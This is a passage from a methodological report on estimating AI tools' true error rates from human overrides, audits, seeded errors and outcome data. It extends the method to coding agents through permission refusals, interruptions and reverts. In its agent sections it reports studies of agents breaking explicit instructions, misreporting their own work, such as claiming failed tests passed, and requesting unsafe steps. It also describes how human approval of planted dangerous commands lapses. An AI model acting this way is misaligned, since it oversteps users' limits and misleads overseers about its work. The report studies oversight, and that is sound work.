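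*How Context Matters*, a study of how Polish clerks supervised the algorithm, found that policy, organisation, professional norms and technology all affected their oversight. The job centres were short of staff, so clerks had less time to question a profile. The ministry had introduced profiling partly to gain more control over how the centres allocated employment programmes, so clerks may have felt pressure to comply. They may also have seen little point in changing a profile. Before the reform, fewer than 13% of registered unemployed people received a place on a programme, so someone moved to a better profile might still not have received one.

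Legal risk can discourage overrides too. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that doctors who disagree with an AI could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. A doctor who believes this has a reason to accept a doubtful output, even without pressure from a manager.

The council could tell some of these explanations apart by comparing decisions under different conditions. If caseworkers override 8% of recommendations on quiet days and 2% on busy days, and the claims are similar, workload is a likely cause of the difference. To look for pressure from managers, the council could compare a team's override rates before and after its manager starts publishing each person's acceptance rate. To look for deference, it could hide the recommendation for a random sample of claims. If caseworkers disagree with the tool on 15% of those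 claims but override only 5% of the recommendations they can see, the recommendation is changing their decisions.

That change could be an improvement if the tool is usually right, so the council also needs to know which decisions were correct. It can have experts judge a sample of claims, or it can use seeded errors, which are known wrong outputs placed among real ones. The same doubts about acceptances arise when programmers approve an AI agent's actions one after another.

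### Failures that leave no override

In the experiments, a person saw each wrong output and could have rejected it. Gaube and colleagues point out that catching an error depends on whether it is detectable, whether the reviewer can identify it, and whether the reviewer can do anything useful about it. In many failures at least one of these conditions is missing, so even conscientious reviewers record no override.

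In the simplest case, a system produces no output when it should, as when the thyroid test alert stopped working after another system changed a drug's code. A missing risk assessment has the same effect. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents had* (2025) reports that 5,785 (79%) of the 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents in Catalan prisons between 2017 and 2022 had no valid risk assessment at the time. Either staff had not yet carried one out or it had passed its six-month limit. The validators had no current rating to override for these prisoners, and the official's figure of 95% agreement doesn't cover them.

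Other systems don't pass the case to anyone who would examine it closely. RisCanvi starts with a ten-item screening. Staff complete the full 43-item assessment only for violent offenders, for inmates with a high screening result, or when they consider it necessary. If the screening wrongly rates someone as low risk, staff may never do the full assessment that might have exposed the mistake. The council would have a similar problem if the rent tool approved simple claims automatically and sent only the doubtful ones to caseworkers. Its override rate would cover only the doubtful claims, and wrong automatic approvals would not appear in the log.

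Some errors become visible only after the decision. A validator can't know on the day of a prisoner's release whether that person will reoffend, and may never find out. Dribia, a Spanish audit firm, examined the Catalan justice ministry's data from 2015 to 2020 and found no serious discriminatory bias by age, gender or nationality, according to Euronews (2024). But the tool had failed to detect that inmates under 30 who committed violence in prison were likely to reoffend. A validator who saw a few such inmates a year would have had little chance of noticing the pattern.

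Appeals might reveal some late errors, but AlgorithmWatch reports that inmates in Catalonia would find it very difficult to appeal against a RisCanvi result, because judges regard the prison administration as the real decision-maker. The validators' formal power to override the tool therefore makes its errors harder for anyone else to challenge.

The hardest errors to find are those the reviewer would make too. Suppose the council trained its rent tool on past decisions, and for years its caseworkers had wrongly counted a certain student grant as income. The tool will learn to do the same, and caseworkers will accept its recommendations because they would have made the same decision. A blind second opinion from a colleague won't help, since the colleague learned the job in the same office. A tribunal judge who read the regulations might see the mistake, but only if one of the students appealed.

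## Estimating the true error rate from overrides and independent checks

To count missed errors, the council has to check some of the recommendations that caseworkers accepted. Suppose caseworkers again overrode 768 of the rent tool's 10,000 recommendations, but nobody knows how many recommendations were wrong. The council draws a random audit sample from both the overrides and the acceptances, and experts judge each case independently.

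| | Share of all recommendations | Checked | Found wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Overrides | 7.68% | 200 | 104 | 52% |
| Acceptances | 92.32% | 600 | 26 | 4.33% |

Adding the two rows would give 130 errors in 800 checks, or 16%. That is far too high, because overrides make up a quarter of the sample but only one in thirteen of all recommendations. The council should instead multiply the share wrong in each group by that group's share of all recommendations:

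$$0.0768 \times 0.52 + 0.9232 \times 0.0433 \approx 0.080$$

About 8.0% of recommendations were wrong. The two terms are almost equal, so caseworkers overrode about half of the errors, a detection rate of 50%. The same figures give a false override rate of 4%.

With *W* for a group's share of all recommendations, *p* for the share found wrong and *n* for the number checked, the standard error is

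$$\sqrt{\sum \frac{W^2\,p(1-p)}{n}} \approx 0.0081$$

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from roughly 6.4% to 9.6%. The detection rate is less certain, at about 40% to 60%.

Acceptances account for almost 90% of the variance in this estimate, so extra checks are most useful on acceptances. Checking another 100 overrides would narrow the margin only from 1.60 percentage points to 1.57, while checking another 100 acceptances would narrow it to 1.49. Reaching a margin of one point would take about 1,900 checked acceptances.

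A more efficient approach is to check more of the acceptances most likely to be wrong. Suppose a fifth of acceptances took less than a minute, and 15% of those are wrong, compared with 1.7% of the rest. The council could divide its 800 checks into about 155 overrides, 265 quick acceptances and 380 slower ones, which would reduce the margin to 1.4 points. It would then need to weight each of the three groups separately.

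### Why checking only the overrides fails

If the council checked only the overrides, every error it knew of would be one that a caseworker had caught. This is verification bias, which arises when a test's result affects who gets the more reliable check.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a hypothetical example from cancer screening. A scan looks abnormal in 100 of 500 patients. Of these, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Only 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans have a biopsy, which finds cancer in five. Among the patients with biopsies, the scan detects 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%.

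In 1983, Begg and Greenes proposed a correction that scales each group up to its full size. Two-thirds of the 100 abnormal scans gives 67 cancers, and one-eighth of the 400 normal scans gives 50. The scan therefore detected 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%. The weighted audit uses the same arithmetic, with overrides in place of abnormal scans.

Checks on medical AI often focus on disagreements. In a trial of AI for prioritising chest X-rays, *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, specialists reviewed X-rays on which the AI had found something that the radiology report had not. This can find overlooked cancers, but it can't count the abnormalities that both the AI and the radiologist missed. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, reports that experts typically advise against estimating accuracy by retesting only the disputed cases, because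 the estimates are biased. Studies also often fail to follow up patients who appear healthy. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* found that only seven of 13 studies had checked a registry for later cancers in women who screened negative.

The correction assumes that nothing except the override decision affects who gets checked. If the council audited acceptances only when an applicant appealed, it would probably find a high error rate and wrongly apply it to all 9,232. Selecting cases at random within each group avoids this.

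The sample of acceptances also has to be large enough to contain errors. In the screening example, finding one cancer instead of two among the 40 normal scans would raise the corrected detection rate from 77% to 87%, and finding none would raise it to 100%. Cronin and Vickers cite a study of a cervical cancer test that found no missed cases and reported a corrected detection rate of 100%. They calculate that a single missed case would have reduced it to 70%. If the council checked only 60 acceptances and found no errors, there could still be about 450 errors among the 9,232.

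### Keeping auditors independent

Auditors, like caseworkers, are prone to automation bias. If they can see the tool's recommendation and side with it in a third of the cases where it is wrong, the estimated error rate falls from 8% to 5.3%, and the council may conclude that the tool is better than it is. Auditors who can see the caseworker's decision may defer to it, or may look harder for faults in the tool because they know someone rejected its advice.

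The council should therefore use blind second opinions, as when checking doubtful overrides, and should also remove the reason code and any comments from each file. Someone other than the auditor then compares each answer with the tool's. Overrides and acceptances also need the same standard of checking. If a lawyer checked the overrides and a clerk checked the acceptances less carefully, the audit would probably undercount the missed errors. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* calls this unequal checking differential verification.

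*How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, an interview study, found that comparing AI results with radiology reports was fairly common. This is weaker than an independent check, because a radiologist who saw the AI's result before writing the report may have repeated its mistake. In *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), the UK's Royal College of Radiologists prefers to check AI results against pathology results or the patient's final outcome, but accepts the radiologist's report or follow-up scans as alternatives.

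An auditor has to read a written output, such as a summary of an applicant's file, to judge it, so complete blinding is impossible. But the auditor can first list the facts a good summary should contain, then read the summary without knowing whether the caseworker accepted it.

Even blind auditors make mistakes, and these have a large effect when wrong recommendations are rare. Suppose auditors recognise 90% of wrong recommendations but also mark 3% of correct ones as wrong. The estimated error rate rises from 8% to 10%. Among acceptances it rises from 4.3% to 6.8%, because auditors have so many correct recommendations to misjudge. Caseworkers would then appear to catch only 37% of errors instead of 50%. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* describes the same effect in medicine, and recommends having several experts read the same cases so that researchers can measure the experts' reliability and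 correct for it.

Two auditors should therefore judge each case separately, with a third to settle disagreements about facts or clear rules. Other disagreements have no right answer because the rules leave room for judgement, so the council can report the error rate as a range. Suppose both auditors call 90 of the 200 overridden recommendations wrong, and only one of them objects to another 28. Of the 600 accepted recommendations, both call 18 wrong and only one objects to another 20. Counting only the errors on which both agree gives an error rate of 6.2%, and counting every objection gives 10.4%, before allowing for sampling error. A third auditor's vote would give a single figure but hide how much it depends on interpretation.

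### Correcting the override rate with seeded errors

The council can also estimate the error rate by measuring its reviewers. It adds seeded errors to the caseworkers' queue to learn the detection rate, *H*, and known correct recommendations to learn the false override rate, *F*. If a share *θ* of real recommendations is wrong, caseworkers override a share *H* of those and a share *F* of the rest. The override rate, *r*, is therefore

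$$r = \theta H + (1-\theta)F = F + \theta(H-F)$$

Subtracting *F* from both sides and dividing by *H* − *F* gives

$$\theta = \frac{r-F}{H-F} = \frac{0.0768-0.04}{0.50-0.04} = 0.08$$

The formula comes from *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978), which showed that the share of people who test positive is a poor estimate of how common a disease is. Here, the caseworker's review corresponds to the test and a wrong recommendation corresponds to the disease.

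The correction has become popular for evaluating language models that grade other models' answers. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for its uncertainty. In the notation used here, with *n* real recommendations, *m*₁ known wrong ones and *m*₀ known correct ones, the variance is approximately

$$\frac{1}{(H-F)^2}\left[\frac{r(1-r)}{n} + \frac{(1-\theta)^2F(1-F)}{m_0} + \frac{\theta^2H(1-H)}{m_1}\right]$$

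With 200 correct and 200 wrong recommendations as test cases, the council's estimate would be 8% plus or minus 5.7 points, which is almost useless. Most of the uncertainty comes from the false override rate, because correct recommendations far outnumber wrong ones. Lee and colleagues suggest running a small pilot, then dividing the remaining checks between the two kinds to minimise the variance. For 800 test cases, the best split is about 655 correct recommendations and 145 wrong ones, which gives a margin of 3.5 points. The audit's margin was 1.6 points with the same number of checks.

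Seeding results can stay valid longer than audit results. In the first section's example, the model improved until 100 of its 10,000 outputs were wrong, and reviewers with unchanged habits overrode 446. If the council applied the shares from its old audit, 52% and 4.33%, it would estimate an error rate of 6.5%. The correction gives (0.0446 − 0.04)/0.46, or 1%, which is the true rate. Lee and colleagues prefer the correction for this reason, but it works only if *H* and *F* have stayed the same.

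### When the correction fails

Small mistakes in the two reviewer rates can change the answer considerably. These estimates all use the same override rate of 7.68%:

| Detection rate | False override rate | Estimated error rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 4% | 8.0% |
| 50% | 3% | 10.0% |
| 50% | 5% | 6.0% |
| 40% | 4% | 10.2% |
| 70% | 4% | 5.6% |

The last row shows what happens if the seeded errors are too easy. Caseworkers catch 70% of them but only 50% of real errors, so the council underestimates the number of real errors. This is likely, because people who invent errors tend to make them obvious. Taking examples from the override log has the same drawback, since a caseworker has already caught every one of them. A better set of seeded errors would draw equally on overridden and missed errors from the audit, because caseworkers catch about half of the tool's real errors.

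The formula also gives unreliable estimates when reviewers can barely tell wrong outputs from correct ones. Suppose tired caseworkers override 10% of wrong recommendations and 6% of correct ones. With a true error rate of 8%, the override rate is 6.3%. If the council measures the false override rate as 5.5% instead of 6%, it will estimate an error rate of 18%, and if it measures 6.5%, the estimate will be −5%. Ausvet's *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, an online calculator for the formula, explains that a result below zero is inconsistent with the assumed rates. If caseworkers override wrong and correct recommendations at the same rate, the overall override rate is the same however many errors the tool makes, and the formula divides by zero.

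The reviewer rates may no longer apply after a model update, because the new version may make subtler mistakes or caseworkers may check its output less carefully. In the earlier example of an update that doubled the rent tool's error rate from 8% to 16%, the old reviewer rates would give an estimate of only 1.9%, which looks like an improvement.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case of this reversal, in which language models graded two other models' answers to exam questions. On biology questions, the gap equivalent to *H* − *F* for one grader was 0.09 with the first model's answers and 0.38 with the second's. When Fiedler used one set of grader rates for both models, one comparison ranked the wrong model higher with high confidence. He recommends measuring the gap separately for each model before trusting a comparison. The council would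 therefore need new test cases after every major update.

The correction does not remove uncertainty about the reviewers, and a report that gives only the corrected figure hides that uncertainty. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected the difference between two sets of model responses from 11.3 points to 3.2, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7. The calculation also allowed for the possibility that perfect scores might be due to luck. For example, if caseworkers catch all 20 seeded errors, their true detection rate could still be as low as 86%.

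Decisions by the same caseworker also tend to be alike, so 800 test cases shared among eight people provide less information than 800 independent decisions. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) faced a similar problem when estimating how often pairs of comments on scientific papers made the same point. The researchers repeatedly resampled whole papers instead of single pairs and recalculated the result each time. The council could resample caseworkers in the same way, which would usually give a wider interval that better reflects the uncertainty.

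### Planting errors safely

Airports have long tested security screeners with seeded errors. Software inserts pictures of weapons and other prohibited items into X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices them. The inserted images vary in difficulty, and some look unrealistic. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends using a large, representative collection of images and gathering enough results on each screener before judging them. A caseworker who catches five of ten seeded errors could have a true detection rate anywhere from 19% to 81%.

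The council should use only closed or fictitious claims for seeded refusals. If a caseworker accepted a seeded refusal on a live claim, a real family could be left without help with their rent, whereas a screener who misses a fictional gun has not let a real one through. The software should block any payment, letter or change to an applicant's record that a test case would trigger, and tell the caseworker about the test as soon as they have decided. It should also keep test cases out of the ordinary override log and any data used to retrain the tool.

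*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing AI judgement in science, describes how to build the cases. The tester establishes the right answer independently, keeps a verified copy and introduces one known error into another copy. The council could take a closed claim with a confirmed income of £1,600 and show a caseworker a recommendation to refuse it based on a misread figure of £2,600. If the tester changed several details at once, nobody would know which one the caseworker had noticed.

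In hospitals, a test case placed among real ones could delay urgent work or end up in someone's medical record. The Royal College of Radiologists recommends that staff practise overriding incorrect AI results in a simulation or offline. But people who know they are being tested will probably look more carefully than usual, so the measured detection rate is best treated as an upper estimate.

Staff should know that some cases are tests, but not which ones. They should also know that managers will see only group results; otherwise, staff will have a reason to override anything doubtful. The proportion of seeded errors should stay low. If errors suddenly become twice as common, caseworkers may become more alert until the test ends, and the council would then overestimate how many errors they usually catch. The 800 test cases would also add 8% to the work of reviewing 10,000 claims and take some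 time away from real applicants.

### Outcomes that decisions hide

Auditors can decide a rent claim from its documents, but they may have to wait for the outcome to check a prediction, and the reviewer's decision can prevent that outcome from ever occurring. Nobody learns whether a borrower would have repaid a loan that the bank refused, or whether a defendant would have come back to court if the judge had not detained them. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* and pointed out that the cases with known outcomes are not a random sample.

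In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes encountering this problem while advising a small-loans company. Repayment records showed who was right when a loan officer had approved an applicant the model would have refused, but not when the officer had refused an applicant the model would have approved, because no loan was made.

Without further assumptions, the bank can only calculate a range for the default rate among the tool's recommended approvals. Suppose the tool recommends 1,000 approvals, loan officers approve 900 of them, and 45 of those borrowers default. The rate is 4.5% if all 100 refused applicants would have repaid, and 14.5% if all 100 would have defaulted. The width of the range equals the share of recommendations that officers overrode, so the more they override, the less the bank can learn from outcomes about whether the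 overrides were right.

Differences between reviewers can narrow the range. Contraction, a method from Lakkaraju and colleagues, starts with the most lenient reviewer. Suppose two loan officers each receive 1,000 applicants at random. One approves 900, while the other approves 800, of whom 40 default. The analyst uses the tool to remove the 100 borrowers it rates riskiest from the lenient officer's 900, which leaves 800 with known outcomes. If 24 of them defaulted, the lenient officer and the tool together chose better than the strict officer. The lenient officer contributed to that result by turning away 100 people, some of whom the tool might have approved.

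Another method extrapolates the trend across reviewers to a hypothetical reviewer who approves everyone. Suppose officers who approve 70%, 80% and 90% of applicants have default rates of 3%, 4% and 5% among those they approve. Extending a straight line through these points gives an estimate of 6% for all applicants. This requires random assignment, because otherwise the strict officers may have received riskier applicants. It also assumes that the line continues past the last observation. The 6% estimate implies that 15% of the applicants refused by the most lenient officers would have defaulted. If 30% of them would have, the overall rate would be 7.5%.

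Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, applied this approach to 595,186 New York City cases and 268 bail judges. They built an algorithm to recommend whom to release, and estimated that it would recommend release 7.9 percentage points more often for white defendants than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Using only defendants whom judges had released would have made the estimated gap 1.2 points smaller. Selective labels therefore had only a modest effect on this measure, but establishing that required estimating the correction.

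Neither method helps with cases that every reviewer refuses. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that standard corrections require every kind of case to have some chance of a known outcome. One proposed remedy assumes that reviewers are right when they consistently refuse the same kind of applicant. This is dangerous for an organisation looking for failures, because any prejudice the reviewers share would be counted as correct judgement. Reviewers may also know things that the file omits. In that situation, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) can give only ranges, not exact estimates, unless it assumes that the recorded information explains who was selected.

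A randomised trial can measure the difference in accuracy between people with the tool and people without it, as Ben-Michael and colleagues showed with a bail study that randomly varied whether judges saw the tool's recommendation. Suppose loan officers with the tool and loan officers without it each approve 900 of 1,000 randomly assigned applicants, and 45 of the first group's borrowers default, compared with 60 of the second's. Random assignment should give both groups about the same number of potential defaulters, so the officers with the tool must have refused about 15 more of them. The total number of potential defaulters remains unknown, but it cancels out of the comparison. The tool's own accuracy can still only be given as a range.

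Outcomes can also mislead when they arrive. If a tool predicts that a tenant will fall behind on rent and a caseworker then arranges help, the tenant may pay on time, making a sound prediction look wrong. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of research and industry practice, lists this problem among the main obstacles to monitoring, along with outcomes that arrive late or never. *TRIAGE*, a review of diagnostic AI, describes one solution, running the system silently so that clinicians don't see its predictions. The predictions then can't influence treatment, though the clinicians' own decisions still can. Silent running is most practical before launch or for a new version, since staff don't benefit from predictions they can't see.

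Sometimes expert opinion is the only evidence left. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,497 patients after cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, doctors had withdrawn or limited life support, or another fatal condition had intervened, so nobody could know whether the patient would have regained consciousness. Three to five experts reviewed each of these cases and estimated the chance of recovery if treatment had continued, on a seven-step scale from no chance to more likely than not.

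Shen and colleagues did not treat the experts' estimates as the truth or assume that experts who disagreed had made mistakes, because the outcome itself may have been uncertain. They scored prediction models against real outcomes for patients who had them, and separately against the experts' estimates for the other patients. Models that ranked the patients with real outcomes about equally well could give very different probabilities for the others. A bank could report its tool's results in the same way, with a default rate for the loans it made and a range of expert estimates for those it refused.

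## Overrides of AI agents: refused permissions, interruptions and undone work

The methods so far assume that a system produces one output, which a person accepts or overrides. An AI agent works in many steps, such as reading files, editing them and running commands, and a person can object at any of them. For example, a programmer at the council might ask a coding agent to raise the income limit in the rent tool. She refuses its request to run a test on live claims, stops it when it starts rewriting letters to applicants, and corrects one of its edits by hand. She then accepts the finished code, but two weeks later a colleague undoes the whole change. A log of final decisions would record her acceptance but miss the refusal, the interruption, the correction and the reversal.

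| Override | What it may indicate | Other explanations | Divide by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused permission | An unsafe or unwanted step | The user prefers to do it personally | Requests shown to the user |
| Rejected plan | A wrong goal or approach | The plan helped the user think of a better idea | Plans shown |
| Interruption | The agent is off course or stuck | The user already has what they need | Turns, or hours of agent work |
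| Edit or deletion | A poor result | Personal taste, or an experiment that ended | Lines or changes produced |
| Reverted change | A defect that someone found later | The organisation changed its policy | Changes adopted, followed for equal periods |
| Abandoned session | Failure of the whole task | Priorities changed | Sessions started |

The same behaviour can look rare or common depending on whether refusals are measured per request or per task. If programmers refuse 3% of permission requests and a task involves 50 requests, about 78% of tasks will include at least one refusal, assuming refusals are independent. The rate per request also depends on how the agent divides up its work. If an update halves the number of requests by combining commands, and programmers still refuse the same number, the refusal rate doubles to 6%.

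Rates per request are best for studying particular commands, and rates per task are best for judging whether a new version does the work better. Sessions are easier to count than tasks, but one task can take several sessions. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* analyses supervision by session because productivity measures fit sessions better than turns. A turn is everything the agent does between two messages from the user, so turns vary widely in length. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the median turn in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, lasted about 45 seconds, while the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes in early January 2026. Interruptions per hour of agent work are therefore a useful second measure.

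### What users approve and refuse

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests turned off, and steps taken with requests off don't belong in the denominator of approval or refusal rates.

People may find a plan easier to judge than a command, and rejecting a plan early saves more work. Independent data also suggest that users pay attention to plans. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. Finishing a plan made up only 0.1% of the agents' actions but was the last action in 14.7% of the turns that users interrupted.

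An approval rate of 97% could mean that nearly all commands are safe or that users barely read them. To test this, Anthropic had an outside firm plant one dangerous command in each of 1,053 paid testers' sessions. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, which fits the approval fatigue described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than real users.

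With a detection rate this low, refusals are almost no help in estimating how many commands are dangerous. Under the correction formula for seeded errors, an overall refusal rate of 3% would imply that about 9% of commands were dangerous if users refused 2% of safe ones, but only 1% if they refused 2.9%.

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with an automated check, which became the default for new sessions on several plans from 14 August 2026. The check blocked 89% of the same planted commands. An automated block isn't an override, because no reviewer made the decision, so a log should record it separately. The change also means that human refusals before and after it aren't directly comparable. Claude Code returns to manual approval after the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, so people now see more doubtful requests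 and may refuse a larger share of them even if the agent hasn't changed.

### Whether experienced users supervise differently

Anthropic's February study found that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions also increased with experience, from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic attributes both increases to experienced users watching the agent and intervening when something goes wrong, instead of approving each step.

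This is plausible, partly because users who turn off permission requests can no longer refuse them and have to interrupt instead. But the change in approval settings probably doesn't explain the whole rise. That would require users to interrupt about 1% of turns in sessions with manual approval and 21% in sessions with automatic approval, assuming all sessions had the same number of turns. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, and that the default settings push newcomers towards manual approval. The sample included only people who had signed up since 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have worked differently from the start.

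People who give agents more freedom may not make up for it with closer checks. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that those who granted more autonomy also tended to approve actions without close review, and were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. However, 57% of respondents said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. The survey did not measure how often they interrupted the agent, so it doesn't rule out Anthropic's explanation.

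The mix of users affects the interruption rate, just as the mix of caseworkers affects the override rate. If newcomers' share of turns grew from half to three-quarters, the interruption rate would fall from 7% to 6% on Anthropic's figures, with no change in the model. The council could again compare each programmer's interruption rate with their own earlier rate, on similar tasks and with the same model version. When a new version arrives, the council could give it to a random half of the programmers first.

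A falling rate can also accompany real improvement. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks, as judged by Claude, doubled. In the *SWE-chat* data, by contrast, Claude Code users interrupted about 4.5% of turns, a rate that stayed fairly stable from January to September 2026. The collection includes sessions with other companies' agents, such as OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, but Baumann and colleagues calculated this rate only for Claude Code. Their data also leave out sessions in which users abandoned all of the agent's work, which may be the most serious overrides.

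### Stable reverts and thinner review

A team may notice an agent's mistake only after adopting its code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had ordered developers to double their output with AI. Code changes per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The share of changes that undid an earlier change, known as reverts, fell slightly.

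Meanwhile, the share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews grew to cover about 84% of changes. If less human review had let many more obvious defects through, reverts and urgent fixes should have increased. He and colleagues found no increase in the share of reverts, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is reasonable evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

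A steady revert share is weaker evidence that quality stayed the same when output is growing. Growth lowers the share because a month's reverts often undo changes from earlier months, when the team made fewer changes. If a team makes 1,000 changes in March and 1,300 in April, and reverts 2% of March's changes in April, those 20 reverts are about 1.5% of April's total. Tracking each month's changes for the same number of days would remove this distortion.

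Some defects also don't cause a visible failure that would prompt a revert, so a team can keep insecure code for years without noticing. Baumann and colleagues ran an automated security scanner on code before and after each change. It found 0.47 new weaknesses per 1,000 lines in sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code, compared with 0.12 where people wrote it all. The sessions involved different projects and tasks, so the agent may not account for the whole gap.

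Human review has declined elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations and found that, by June 2026, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of the early-2024 rate for changes made with AI and 46% for other changes. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that teams closed most of the changes people made with AI without explicitly reviewing them. A company could check whether quality has fallen by having engineers examine a random sample of changes from before and after review declined, including changes that nobody reverted.

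### Reason codes for agents

An agent needs reason codes that cover its conduct during a task as well as the result. The council could use these:

| Reason code | Example | First follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong goal | Raises the savings limit instead of the income limit | Check whether the request was ambiguous |
| Beyond what was allowed | Rewrites letters that the programmer had ruled out | Check whether the agent still had the instruction |
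| Unsafe step | Asks to run a test on live claims | Repeat the task in an isolated copy |
| Poor result | Applies the new limit only to some households | Run test claims |
| False report | States that all tests passed when two failed | Compare the statement with the command log |
| Too slow or costly | Repeats a failing test for 20 minutes | Compare with similar tasks |
| User changed their mind or took over | The council postpones the new limit | None |

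The last code matters because many overrides are unrelated to a failure. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 interruptions, 7% happened because users had enough help to continue alone, 7% because they wanted to take the next step themselves, and 5% because they changed the requirements. These 19% give no sign of an error. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Rejected code isn't always faulty either. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) cites a study by Watanabe and colleagues of 92 Claude Code changes that were rejected, mostly for reasons such as their size or a competing solution.

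*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for the other codes. The study identified 16,118 episodes in which developers objected to an agent's conduct or work. The agent had broken an explicit instruction in 38% of them, misread the developer's intention in 27%, misreported its own work in 23% and written faulty code in 18%. An episode could fall into several categories. False reports deserve a separate code because they can lead a user to accept unfinished work. The user's request, as well as the agent, can be the source of a "wrong goal" override, since the developer had left out something important in 44% of the misread cases.

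Only 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse, mostly when an agent crossed an explicit limit on what it was allowed to do. The council should investigate every "unsafe step" promptly instead of waiting for a pattern.

Reproducing a failure is harder with an agent, because it may take a different path on the second run and the user's recorded replies may no longer make sense. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) uses a language model to simulate the user, based on what that person wanted and objected to in the original session. In a test on 89 sessions, one agent had instructions to repeat the actions users had objected to, and another to avoid them. The second agent did better in 66% of comparisons, counting ties as half, so the simulated users could partly tell good conduct from bad. But about half of the replays included a request for extra work the real user had never made.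 An investigator should treat such a replay as a lead and check it against the original session.

### Assigning codes from transcripts

People often type what is wrong right after stopping an agent, so a language model can assign the reason code and they don't have to fill in a form. The software first finds each refusal, interruption or undone change in the log and removes names and passwords. It then gives the model the original request, the agent's steps and the user's next message. The model chooses a code and quotes the words that support it, or answers "cannot tell".

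Episodes that a model extracts from logs need a second check. When Tang and colleagues had a model verify the 29,896 episodes it had extracted, it kept only 54%. The first pass had sometimes flagged conduct as objectionable when the developer had not complained about it, or attributed failures to agents without the necessary evidence in the log. Experts judged 93% of a sample of the remaining episodes to be genuine. The model's labels matched the experts' 84% of the time for the form of the failure, but only 72% for its cause and 64% for its severity. The council could therefore use a model to sort overrides by form of failure and leave the causes to an investigator.

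The definition of an objection can matter even more than the model's accuracy. Baumann and colleagues report that Claude Code users pushed back after about 46% of turns, but they also counted cases where users changed their requirements. Tang and colleagues, who drew partly on an earlier version of the same data, found only about five episodes per 100 turns in command-line sessions, probably in large part because they required evidence of a breakdown.

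The 46% figure also depends on a model that classified messages as pushback or not, and it agreed with human labels 79% of the time. If the model was equally accurate on pushback and other messages, the corrected rate would be about 43%. If it caught 90% of real pushback but wrongly flagged 32% of other messages, the corrected rate would be 24%.

The council could check the model's codes by asking programmers for a one-click reason after a random 5% of overrides, without showing them the code the model chose. Suppose that in 300 answers, programmers report 60 changes of mind, but the model labels only 25 of them that way and the other 35 "wrong goal". A message such as "No, use the other file" could fit either code. The council would learn from the answers that its count of wrong goals was too high, and could correct the count or rewrite the model's instructions.

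The council should also ask programmers whether they fixed or discarded anything after a random sample of turns with no recorded override. Transcripts miss corrections that programmers make without telling the agent, especially to small coding errors that are quicker to fix than to explain. Programmers' answers can also be wrong, since a programmer who forgot to mention a limit may believe that the agent ignored it. Where the programmer's reason code differs from the model's, an investigator should read the original request before deciding which to keep.

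## Using override findings in risk management and post-market monitoring

Once an investigator has confirmed a fault, someone has to decide how urgent it is, protect people in the meantime, get the fault repaired and check the repair. The missing facts at the small office that shares the council's rent tool can illustrate these steps. Over ten weeks, caseworkers there chose code I2 (a relevant fact is missing) for 30 of 1,000 recommendations, almost four times the rate elsewhere.

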